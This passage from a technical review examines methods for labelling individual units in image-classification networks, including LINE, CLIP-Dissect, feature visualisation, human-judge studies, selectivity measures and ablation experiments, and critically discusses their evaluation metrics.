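In the watermark example, INVERT could find the right label only after researchers had worked out what its list lacked. A method that writes its own descriptions does not need such a list. However, its words come from people's captions or another trained model, and a language model can describe a set of barbell pictures as "sport" whether or not the unit represents sport.

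### From captions to experiments

Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN in 2022. They collected human descriptions of the image regions that activate units most strongly and trained a captioning network on them. For a new unit, the network generates a phrase from the unit's top regions. MILAN favors phrases that are much more likely for these regions than for images in general, which rules out descriptions that would suit almost any unit. According to *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), MILAN often misses broad concepts because its descriptions are too narrow.

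CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, describes units without needing human descriptions of them. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures, which can together score how well any phrase fits any picture. CLIP-Dissect records a unit's response to each picture in a large collection, then picks the phrase whose CLIP scores best match those responses. The user must supply the candidate phrases, but no one has to label pictures with them.

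Describe-and-Dissect (Bai and colleagues, 2025) removes the candidate list too. One model captions the image regions that activate the unit most, and a language model condenses the captions into a few possible labels. An image generator then makes pictures for each label, and the method chooses the label whose pictures rank highest by how strongly they activate the unit.

MAIA, a 2024 system by Shaham and colleagues, is a language-model agent that can interpret images and choose what to try next. It has tools to find pictures that activate a unit, generate new pictures and edit existing ones. If the top pictures all showed dogs with collars, MAIA could generate a dog without a collar and a collar without a dog, then compare the responses. It can therefore look for evidence against a label, which captions of the top pictures cannot provide. Zaigrajew and colleagues object that such agents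 are themselves complex and hard to interpret.

### How LINE searches for a label

LINE is a simpler system, which combines a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) with an image generator (Stable Diffusion XL). It needs to know only how strongly a unit responds to each picture, and works as follows:

1. Measure the unit's response to 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Put the five best classes and five random ones on a scoreboard.
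2. Show the scoreboard to the language model, which proposes one new concept of one to three words.
3. Generate five realistic pictures of the concept, with varied camera angles and lighting.
4. Average the unit's response over the five pictures. This average is the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard. (The ten starting classes get their scores from generated pictures too.)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times.
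6. Give the language model the three best concepts and ask for one that sums them up. Score this in the same way.

The concept with the highest score becomes the label. Zaigrajew and colleagues follow the search for one unit near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on Places. At the start, "pool table" scored highest at 0.96, followed by "barbell" (0.67), "exercise mat" (0.59) and "dumbbell" (0.46). "Chocolate sauce", one of the weaker entries, scored 0.18.

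| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exercise mat | 0.59 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weight plate | 0.08 |
| 4 | gym | 1.91 |
| 5 | billiards | 0.71 |
| 6 | strength training | 2.08 |
| 7 | weightlifting | 1.47 |
| 8 | weightlifting equipment | 1.30 |
| 9 | weightlifting | 1.47 |
| 10 | strength | 0.24 |
| Summary | physical exercise | 1.33 |

The loop started poorly with "pool table" but then found "gym", which scored twice as high. It wasted two rounds on concepts it had already scored. The final label was "strength training", and the broader "physical exercise" scored about a third lower.

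In another version of the paper, the search goes from "pool table" to "weightlifting", with a score of 1.46. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66 and reads like a combination of the scored words rather than a description of what the unit responds to.

### Scoring descriptions with generated pictures

Free descriptions are hard to check against labelled photographs, because no collection has labels for every possible phrase. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, instead uses an image generator to make pictures from the proposed description, then compares the unit's responses to them with its responses to a control set of ordinary photographs.

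The main score is the AUC, which INVERT also uses. Here the generated pictures are the examples of the concept and the control pictures are the non-examples. Suppose a unit's responses are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 to three control pictures, and 0.5 and 1.2 to two generated pictures. There are six ways to pair a generated picture with a control picture, and the generated one activates the unit more in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

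Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with other methods on 100 units from each network. They also tested a version of LINE limited to its starting vocabulary.

| Network and training data | LINE | LINE, starting vocabulary only | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18, Places | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
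| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

LINE did best on all four networks, but the language model's proposals added only 0.05 or 0.06 to the AUC. On the ImageNet networks, LINE beat the other methods even when it could choose only from class names. Part of its advantage there must come from how it chooses, since it picks the label whose generated pictures activate the unit most, and CoSy gives higher scores to labels whose generated pictures activate the unit. Both generate pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, but sharing a generator seems to matter little, because LINE still scored 0.90 to 0.95 when it searched with a different one, FLUX.

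A high AUC is also weak evidence that a label is right. For one unit in the ImageNet ResNet-18, LINE proposed "tank" (AUC 1.00), CLIP-Dissect "furnished" (0.97) and INVERT "bear" (0.96), although these labels have no obvious connection. A label scores well as long as pictures of it contain more of whatever the unit responds to than ordinary photographs do.

The results for early layers show the same weakness. LINE's average AUC stayed at about 0.8 or higher in every layer tested, including the earliest, although its search starts from the names of objects and animals. By the usual formula, a unit at the end of ResNet-18's first block has a receptive field 43 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide picture. That is too small to detect a zebra that fills the picture, but a unit that detects stripes would still give "zebra" a high AUC on generated pictures of zebras. Good scores in early layers therefore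 do not show that LINE's labels there are correct, and they are not evidence that the units detect objects, let alone abstract concepts.

### Scores that favour narrow or broad labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines whether such scores can distinguish a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad. Its example pairs a unit that responds only to pets with six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

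| Label | Activating pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Suppose a unit responds to all pets and nothing else. Researchers often show people a unit's top pictures and ask whether a label fits, which measures the percentage of those pictures that the label describes. This cannot separate "pet" from "animal", because both labels fit every picture. The percentage of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit cannot separate "pet" from "dog", because every picture of a pet dog activates it. Intersection over union (IoU), which Network Dissection uses, gives only "pet" a perfect score.

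Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks for 18 scoring methods. The missing labels test starts from a unit's correct concept and deletes half of its labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds random labels until the concept covers twice as many examples, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. The researchers ran the tests on vision and language models and counted how often the score fell by a noticeable amount:

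| Scoring method | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top examples that fit | 99% | 0% |
| AUC, as in CoSy and INVERT | 53% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference, also in CoSy | 60% | 99% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Only five of the 18 methods, including IoU and correlation, passed both tests. The failures matter for abstract concepts because they can make a label that is too broad or too narrow look correct. People rating a unit's top pictures, a method Oikarinen and Weng had themselves used for CLIP-Dissect, would accept "animal" for a unit that detects only dogs, while "dog" would score well on CoSy for a unit that detects all animals.

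The second problem is hard to avoid with generated pictures. In CoSy, only the generated pictures count as examples of a label, so a photograph of a dog in the control set counts as "not a dog". Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that evaluations based on generated pictures favour overly specific labels and should not be the only test.

Correlation uses the unit's whole range of responses. For free descriptions, a model similar to CLIP rates how well each real photograph fits the description, and the ratings are then correlated with the unit's activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that LINE still has the highest average correlations on the two ImageNet networks, 0.057 for ResNet-18 and 0.081 for ResNet-50. Describe-and-Dissect does better on the two Places networks, with 0.064 and 0.057 against LINE's 0.051 and 0.036.

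All these correlations are close to zero. Errors in the ratings may partly explain this, and a unit's small responses may vary for reasons that no short label could capture. Even so, a label with an AUC of 0.97 on generated pictures may be almost useless for predicting how the unit responds across ordinary photographs.

### How often the broader label wins

LINE's summary step is meant to find higher-level concepts, but it seldom produces the final label. When the researchers extended the search to twenty rounds, it supplied about 4% of the final labels. One version of the paper calls the step necessary because it produces the final label more often than any other step. Both can be true because most final labels come from the starting vocabulary and the rest are spread over many rounds.

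Units may represent broad concepts despite the low figure, because LINE scores a label by the unit's average response to pictures of it. Suppose a unit responds to every bird, at 3.0 for parrots and 2.8 for all others. Pictures of assorted birds will average slightly less than 3.0, so LINE will choose "parrot". A category's average can never exceed that of its best member, so a broad label can score highest only if the generator's pictures for it happen to activate the unit unusually strongly.

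The size of the gap between the specific labels and the summary label is more informative. For one unit in an ImageNet ResNet-50, "ptarmigan" scored 2.91 and the summary label "bird" scored 2.80. This unit may well respond to birds in general, but a few generated pictures of typical birds cannot establish that. Birds also look more alike than animals in general do. For a unit in the ImageNet ResNet-18, "washer" scored 6.79 and "gong" 6.77, but the summary label "metal object" scored only 1.21. Washers and gongs are both round, and if the generator drew a washing machine, its door is round too. The language model apparently picked the wrong common feature, and a word for the shape might have scored much better.

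Another unit shows that a gap between label scores can be hard to interpret. Its best label, "gatherer", scored 1.33, compared with 1.09 for "harvest machine" and 0.90 for "thresher". The summary label "farming" scored 0.52. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that the unit is specific to harvesting and that pictures of farming contain too much else. If so, "farming" describes the general subject of the pictures but is too broad for what the unit responds to.

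### Exercise or metal bars?

Even when a broad label scores well, the generalisation may come from the language model. LINE's instructions require each new concept to "generalize, unify, or creatively combine" the best ones so far, and include examples such as going from strawberry and cherry to "red fruit". The language model would therefore propose broad concepts even for a unit that had none. The unit contributes only a number for each set of pictures, and that number depends on what the pictures contain.

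Exercise has no single appearance, so the generator has to draw a typical example, such as a person lifting weights in a gym. A unit that detects rows of metal bars would respond strongly to that picture. "Physical exercise" scored 1.33, an average over five pictures. If the unit responded at 2.2 to three pictures of weight racks and not at all to two pictures of joggers, its average would be 1.32. A unit that detects exercise and responded at about 1.3 to all five would have nearly the same score.

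"Strength training" would also score higher than "physical exercise" for a unit that detects bars, because more pictures of strength training would contain them. The low scores for "barbell" and "weight plate" are a reason to doubt that one bar or one weight is enough to activate the unit, but it could still detect racks of bars or the look of a gym interior. Detecting a gym interior is plausible in a network trained to name scenes.

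Pictures that separate the features would help to decide:

| Picture | Exercise unit | Metal-bar unit | Gym-interior unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lifting weights in a gym | High | High | High |
| A runner on a forest path | High | Low | Low |
| Press-ups on a beach | High | Low | Low |
| Scaffolding on an empty street | Low | High | Low |
| A row of clothes rails in a shop | Low | High | Low |
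| An empty gym with only mats on the floor | Low | Low | High |

The runner and the scaffolding are the most useful pair of images, because an exercise unit should respond to the runner but not the scaffolding, and a metal-bar unit should do the reverse. A response to a single runner would not establish the concept, since the unit might be responding to bent arms and legs. That explanation would be less likely if the unit also responded to swimmers, rowers and someone on an exercise bike. An exercise unit should also stay inactive for people sitting with bent arms and legs.

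Zaigrajew and colleagues checked labels differently, using an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs that activated a unit. Removing a carousel or a necklace brought the response close to zero in some cases. For another unit, the response rose in two of five pictures after the edit. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or changed other things, so the researchers could not always tell whether the label or the edit was wrong. Even a perfect edit might not show whether a unit responds to "exercise" or to barbells, because an editor that removed the weightlifter would probably remove the barbell too.

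Some abstract concepts cannot be tested fairly with generated pictures. In the search above, "strength training" scored 2.08 and "strength" only 0.24, perhaps because the generator had no standard way to draw strength. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that with highly abstract concepts, the requested lighting and camera angle often affected the pictures more than the concept did. A low score may therefore reflect poor pictures rather than the wrong label. Changing the generator also changed the top label for 80% of the units tested, although the old and new labels were usually related, such as "bookshop" and "bookcase".

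### Using contrasting pictures to choose the label

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasting photographs to label each unit. An earlier method, FALCON, also used them, but only about 20% of units met its criteria for an explainable unit, and it was then applied to groups of units. The newer method labels only single units. It pairs each of the 30 photographs that activate a unit most with the most similar photograph, as measured by CLIP, that activates the unit less than average.

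A model that describes images can look at both pictures in each of these pairs and propose labels for what only the activating pictures contain. The method can then choose among the candidate labels by subtracting what the two pictures have in common.

CLIP represents each picture as a list of numbers, scaled so that the list has length 1 as a vector. If p is the activating picture and c its contrasting partner, the method computes

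v = p − γ (p · c) c

where p · c measures how similar the two pictures are and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. It then combines the results for all pairs, giving more weight to pictures that activate the unit more, and chooses the label closest to the total.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "carton" and "cat". A unit that detects cartons responds to a picture of a cat in a carton, represented as (0.6, 0.8). This vector alone would give the label "cat", because 0.8 is larger than 0.6. The contrasting picture, a cat without a carton, is represented as (0, 1), and its similarity to the first picture is 0.8. With γ = 1, subtracting 0.8 × (0, 1) from (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.6, 0), so the label becomes "carton".

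Bouanani and colleagues tested this on 200 units in each of several networks. They generated pictures of each label and expressed the unit's mean response to them as a percentage of its highest response to any photograph. For ResNet-50, their method scored 34.4%, compared with 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect. Its score rose to 39.1% when an image-describing model added labels based on the activating pictures alone, and to 41.2% when that model was also given the contrasting pictures. For ResNet-101, the advantage over CLIP-Dissect was only about one percentage point before any labels were added. The measure is again a mean response to generated pictures, so it favours narrow labels.

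The method's correlation with real photographs averaged about 24% over all networks, second to about 28% for Linear Explanations, which fits labels to a unit's whole range of activation.

The labels usually became more specific. For a unit in ResNet-50, a method without contrasts gave "resort area", while the new one gave "thatch palm", a tree that often grows in resorts. Sometimes the subtraction removed too much. In another model, a feature for elephants was labeled "elephant tree", which is a plant, because the contrasting pictures showed other animals from the same habitat and subtracting them removed most of the information about animals. Halving γ restored a correct label, "African elephant".

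This approach could partly settle whether the unit detects exercise or metal bars. If it detects bars, a photograph of weightlifting should often be paired with one of people exercising without bars, because the two are close in meaning but only the first activates the unit. The subtraction would then weaken "exercise" and leave something closer to "bars". If the unit detects exercise, a photograph of people exercising without bars would also activate it, so could not serve as a contrast.

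The method looks for pictures that are similar in meaning to those that activate the unit but leave it below its average activation. Scaffolding would probably never appear among the pairs, because it is far from weightlifting in meaning and would activate a bar detector. Someone who suspects that the "exercise" unit actually detects metal bars has to supply pictures of scaffolding separately, or use an agent such as MAIA that can generate them.

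## Testing unit labels with human judges, selectivity measures and ablation

Activation maximisation can also test whether an "exercise" unit really detects metal bars, by generating a picture that strongly activates the unit. A program starts from random noise and calculates the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would raise or lower the unit's activation. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation and repeats the process, often for hundreds of steps. Researchers call this procedure gradient ascent and the final picture a feature visualisation.

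For the 3×3 edge kernel with −1 in its left column and 1 in its right, the gradient is the kernel's weights. Each step darkens the left column of pixels, brightens the right one and leaves the noise in the middle unchanged, until the picture shows a dark-to-bright edge. For a unit in a late layer, the calculation goes back through all the earlier layers, and the raw result usually looks like noise to people. Researchers therefore constrain the search, for example by shifting and rotating the picture between steps, or by allowing only pictures that an image generator can produce.

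Part of what people see in the picture then comes from the constraint. The settings also affect the picture. In an example from Freiesleben, three slightly different runs for a single unit produced shapes resembling cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. The method is attractive because it might separate features that occur together in photographs. Dogs' eyes appear with dogs' faces in photographs, but a synthetic picture could show only the eyes if the unit responds to those.

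### Do the pictures show objects?

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed such pictures to human judges. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and tested all 256 units in conv5, half of the 4,096 units in fc6, and nearly all of the 1,000 output units. The layer fc6 is fully connected, so each of its units has a weight for every value from the convolutional layers and gives one number per image instead of an activation map.

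For each unit, an image generator produced 100 pictures that strongly activated it, and five or six volunteers viewed them in a 10×10 grid. The volunteers said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it simply ("fish" rather than "goldfish"). In training, they saw grids of pictures that shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, and learned to answer no.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | How often the agreed name for those units matched their most activating photograph |
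|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

In conv5, 4.3% of the 256 units is 11 units. Network Dissection had counted 114 object units in the same layer, but it used an AlexNet trained on scenes and showed its judges photographs with the active regions highlighted.

The test was strict, since about 40% of the output units failed it even though each stands for a named category by design. If pictures for true object units in conv5 failed equally often, the real share of object units in that layer would be about 7%, which is still low. The share would be higher if pictures for hidden units are harder to read than those for output units, which they may be.

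The 4.3% also leaves out some units that people can interpret, since a unit whose pictures all showed stripes would count as a failure. Gale and colleagues call colour, shape and texture "abstract concepts", which the judges had to reject. This report uses the term in almost the opposite sense.

### The monarch butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues also recorded AlexNet's activity for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. This allowed them to count a unit's errors as well as its successes. For a given category and a given activation threshold,

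- precision is the share of images above the threshold that belong to the category;
- recall is the share of the category's images that are above the threshold;
- the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that are above the threshold;
- informedness is recall minus the false-alarm rate, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one.

At a high activation threshold, one unit in fc6 has high precision but low recall for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 0.98. The data contain 1,241 monarchs, so recall at that threshold is below 5%, and 72 monarchs do not activate the unit at all.

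Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs but also more images of other things. The unit's informedness, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate, peaks at 0.82. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the threshold at that peak are not monarchs, though the unit's other figures imply slightly less than 99%. They call this percentage the false-alarm rate, but by their own definition that rate is at most about 13%, because 72 monarchs have zero activation and recall therefore cannot exceed 94%.

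Only one image in 581 shows a monarch, so nearly all of the unit's responses can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is below 13%. The first row below shows one combination of figures that gives the unit's informedness. The other two rows describe hypothetical units that are much better.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Informedness | Monarchs above threshold | Other images above threshold | Share that are not monarchs |
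|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 1,142 | 72,030 | 98% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 1,229 | 7,203 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.989 | 1,229 | 720 | 37% |

A unit that responded to 99% of monarch images and only 1% of other images would still be wrong 85% of the times it responded. If the data had as many monarchs as other images, the unit in the first row would be right nine times out of ten. The 99% figure is weak evidence against the unit because it mostly reflects how rare each of the thousand categories is.

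The low recall among the top 60 images is no better as evidence. Sixty images can contain at most 60 monarchs, so even a perfect detector could have reached only 4.8% recall.

A more informative measure is the share of a category's images that activate a unit more than any image from another category does. The highest share in the network was 8%, for a different monarch unit. This standard is harsh, because one exception among some 720,000 images can sharply lower the share, but Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other categories. Monarchs also occur at every level of the fc6 unit's activation, including zero. Gale and colleagues conclude that this unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things, and the problem with base rates doesn't undermine that conclusion. Such a unit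 could still be useful to the network, since later layers can combine it with others.

### Selectivity for a class

A different measure compares averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its mean activation for all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

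The index and precision give very different results for the same network. Of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues examined in fc7, the next fully connected layer, 1,487 had a selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. A unit that responded to a single photograph of a monarch and to nothing else would have a selectivity of 1. One unit in fc7 had a selectivity of 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most common category among its top images was "orangutan", which made up 14% of them.

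Both measures are also unsuitable for broad concepts. Suppose 400 of 1,000 classes are animals, and a unit responds at 1 to every animal and at 0 to everything else. Then μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 399/999, or about 0.4, so the selectivity is only 0.43. Its precision for any one class would be close to zero, because its top images would come from 400 classes. A perfect animal unit would therefore score lower on both measures than a mediocre butterfly unit.

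Gale and colleagues also checked some of Network Dissection's labels, using 100,000 images, 300 of which showed buses. In a VGG-16 trained on Places, the unit that best matched "bus" had a mean activation of 132 for buses and 16 for other images. Buses made up only 45% of its top 100 images, but that was 150 times their share of the data. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" had no buses among its top 100 images. That unit may have responded to the correct part of bus pictures, but its label did not predict which images activated it most.

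### Predicting a unit's response

People who understand what a unit responds to should be able to predict how it will respond to a new picture. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly.

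Without reference images, participants scored close to the 50% expected by chance. They were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Units that had seemed especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones, so the high scores did not depend on choosing easy units.

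Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether synthetic pictures help people tell which part of an image matters to a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more.

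Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic references, and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs or a mixture of the two. Without references, they were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they assumed that a unit responds to the main object. The references added only about seven percentage points, and the synthetic ones had no clear advantage over photographs, even though the task was supposed to suit them.

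Units in larger networks have not proved easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Participants chose between two photographs in each trial, giving more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. With photographs as references, they were right about 80% of the time for every network, and they did no better with any of the newer networks than with GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old.

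These scores come from the easiest possible test, which uses the two photographs that activate the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried slightly less extreme photographs, such as those at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it came close to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, so someone who knew what the unit detects ought to recognise it. Labels based on top images may therefore fail even for images that activate the unit quite strongly.

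People may be able to pass the easy test without recognizing a concept. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a program that approximates participants' choices by measuring how similar a new photograph is to the closest of nine strongly activating images. If comparing appearances is enough, a high score on the test does not show that anyone has understood the unit. The test would also be biased against units for abstract concepts, because a new instance might look nothing like the nine reference images.

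Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another weakness. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry little or no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which is a type of network that does not depend on convolution. The participants could apparently use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer. ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 comparison, but measured against these baselines, ViT-B/32 did better.

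Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this shortcut. Participants either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a response, or described in their own words what causes the response. The researchers tested directions in six vision transformers, not single units, so the scores are weak evidence about kernels. The results still give a reason for caution about labeling units by eye, because participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, a self-supervised network, but pointed least accurately for it (71, where chance is 50 and the best network reached 86).

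The networks with the best scores also tended to respond in small regions, though six networks are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, tests of this kind will favour concepts such as "eye" over relations or social meanings that depend on a whole scene.

### What a unit's favourite picture leaves out

Another problem with synthetic pictures is that networks do not process them like photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made pictures for GoogLeNet's output units, whose correct categories are known, and fed them back into the network. They compared each layer's activity with its activity for photographs of the same category. On their similarity scale, 1 is the usual value for photographs of the same category and 0 is the value for photographs of different categories.

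The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photographed cat as a photographed pizza was. The score rose only in the last third. The difference could be harmless in the early layers, because a recognisable cat may have unusual colours, but it is more troubling in the middle layers, where researchers have used synthetic images to identify object parts.

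Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images which activate a unit most and least cannot guarantee good predictions for other images, unless people already know a great deal about the unit. A simple case shows why. Suppose that two units respond to the amount of metal bars and the number of people exercising in a picture, both measured from 0 to 1:

- unit A = 0.9 × bars + 0.1 × people
- unit B = 0.1 × bars + 0.9 × people

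Units A and B both respond most to a picture full of weightlifters and least to an empty field. A perfect feature visualisation would be the same for both units, and the photographs that activate them most could be the same too. But a picture of scaffolding on an empty street would activate unit A at 0.9 and unit B at 0.1.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but synthetic pictures often help, as the 82% accuracy in the 2020 experiment shows. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them for exploration but not for confirmation. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show almost anything, with little change in its accuracy on photographs.

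### Switching units off

People could predict a unit's response perfectly and still not know what the network uses the unit for. Ablation, or switching a unit off, directly tests this functional role, which is Freiesleben's second condition for representing a concept.

Morcos and colleagues set a unit's activation to zero for all images and measured how much worse the network performed. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, removing more selective units tended to hurt performance less, with a correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and the damage done. The early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

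Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or the pictures that maximise their activation, may be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so the result might not apply to a unit that detects wheels, for example.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that average accuracy hides what a unit does. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to classify 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit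 lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues ran a comparison. They rotated the units into random directions, as in the Network Dissection experiment, and removed those directions instead. The largest losses were smaller than when they removed the original units. Selectivity also mattered when they looked at single classes, because removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class.

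They then tested whether Network Dissection's scores could predict which class that would be. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks and tested it on those of two others. Given only a unit's IoU with each concept in Broden, it picked the correct class out of 365 for 38.7% of units. This is good evidence that the scores carry information about a unit's function, although the classifier used all of a unit's scores and not just its best label.

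*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some single units matter to most classes, some only to particular classes and some to none. Removing several units at once can reduce accuracy much more. In the scene network, removing the five units that mattered most to a class reduced its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

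Bau, Zhu and colleagues obtained a similar result with a VGG-16 in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50%:

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
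| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |

Four of the 512 units accounted for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing, and twenty accounted for almost 90%. Removing these units barely reduced accuracy on the other scenes. When the researchers instead removed the 492 least important units, accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%.

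### Training networks to be more or less selective

A network might have selective units without needing them. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by adding a term to the training objective that encouraged or discouraged class selectivity. Their networks included a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. According to Freiesleben, discouraging selectivity sometimes improved accuracy, while encouraging it reduced accuracy. In a follow-up study, less selective networks were more robust to natural changes in the images, but more selective ones could be more robust to deliberate manipulation.

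Training with dropout can also spread information across more units. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to conv5, removing any one unit reduced accuracy much less on the class it affected most. Using Network Dissection, they also found far fewer interpretable units in that layer, though overall accuracy was only two percentage points lower.

These experiments show that a network can perform well without units dedicated to single classes, but they are weaker evidence about concepts in general. A wheel unit helps to recognise cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity is low. The perfect animal unit described above scores only 0.43. Discouraging class selectivity could in principle make such shared units more common.

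### Do units play the role of their concepts?

Freiesleben is not persuaded by the ablation results. He puts the typical loss for a class at about 8% and treats the 50% loss for waterfalls as an extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably have little effect on its ability to detect airplanes.

The experiments on groups of units cast doubt on that inference, because removing twenty units can do severe damage even when removing one does little. But they do not refute it, because the researchers chose the groups by their effect on a class and not by their labels. A direct test would remove all the units labelled "airplane" at once and check whether the network gets worse at recognizing "hangar" and "airfield" but not unrelated scenes.

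By Freiesleben's standard, the bed unit has part of the functional role of "bed". Removing it makes the network worse at recognising scenes in which beds are an important clue, but the network keeps most of its ability to recognise them. The result also doesn't establish that the unit detects beds, since removing a unit that detects white sheets, or low rectangular shapes indoors, would probably impair recognition of the same scenes.

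Broad categories need a different measure of damage from ablation. If someone removed an animal unit from a network trained on ImageNet, the network might still tell a beagle from a basset hound but mistake animals for objects slightly more often. Spread over 400 animal classes, these errors might not lower accuracy much, either in any one class or overall. It would be better to count how often the network confuses animals with other things and how often it confuses one animal with another. If the unit represents animals in general, removing it should increase the first kind of error much more than the second. That increase should occur for carp and beetles as well as spaniels, because removing a fur unit would mainly affect the spaniels.

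## Experiments with altered images: do networks rely on texture or on local shape?

Ablation alters the network, but researchers can also alter the images and record how the network's answers change. This tests what evidence the whole network uses, without requiring anyone to label individual units. The results also help researchers interpret unit labels, because a discovery method can find only what the network learned in training. If a network recognises objects mainly by their surface texture, a long list of texture units may describe it accurately.

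### A cat with an elephant's skin

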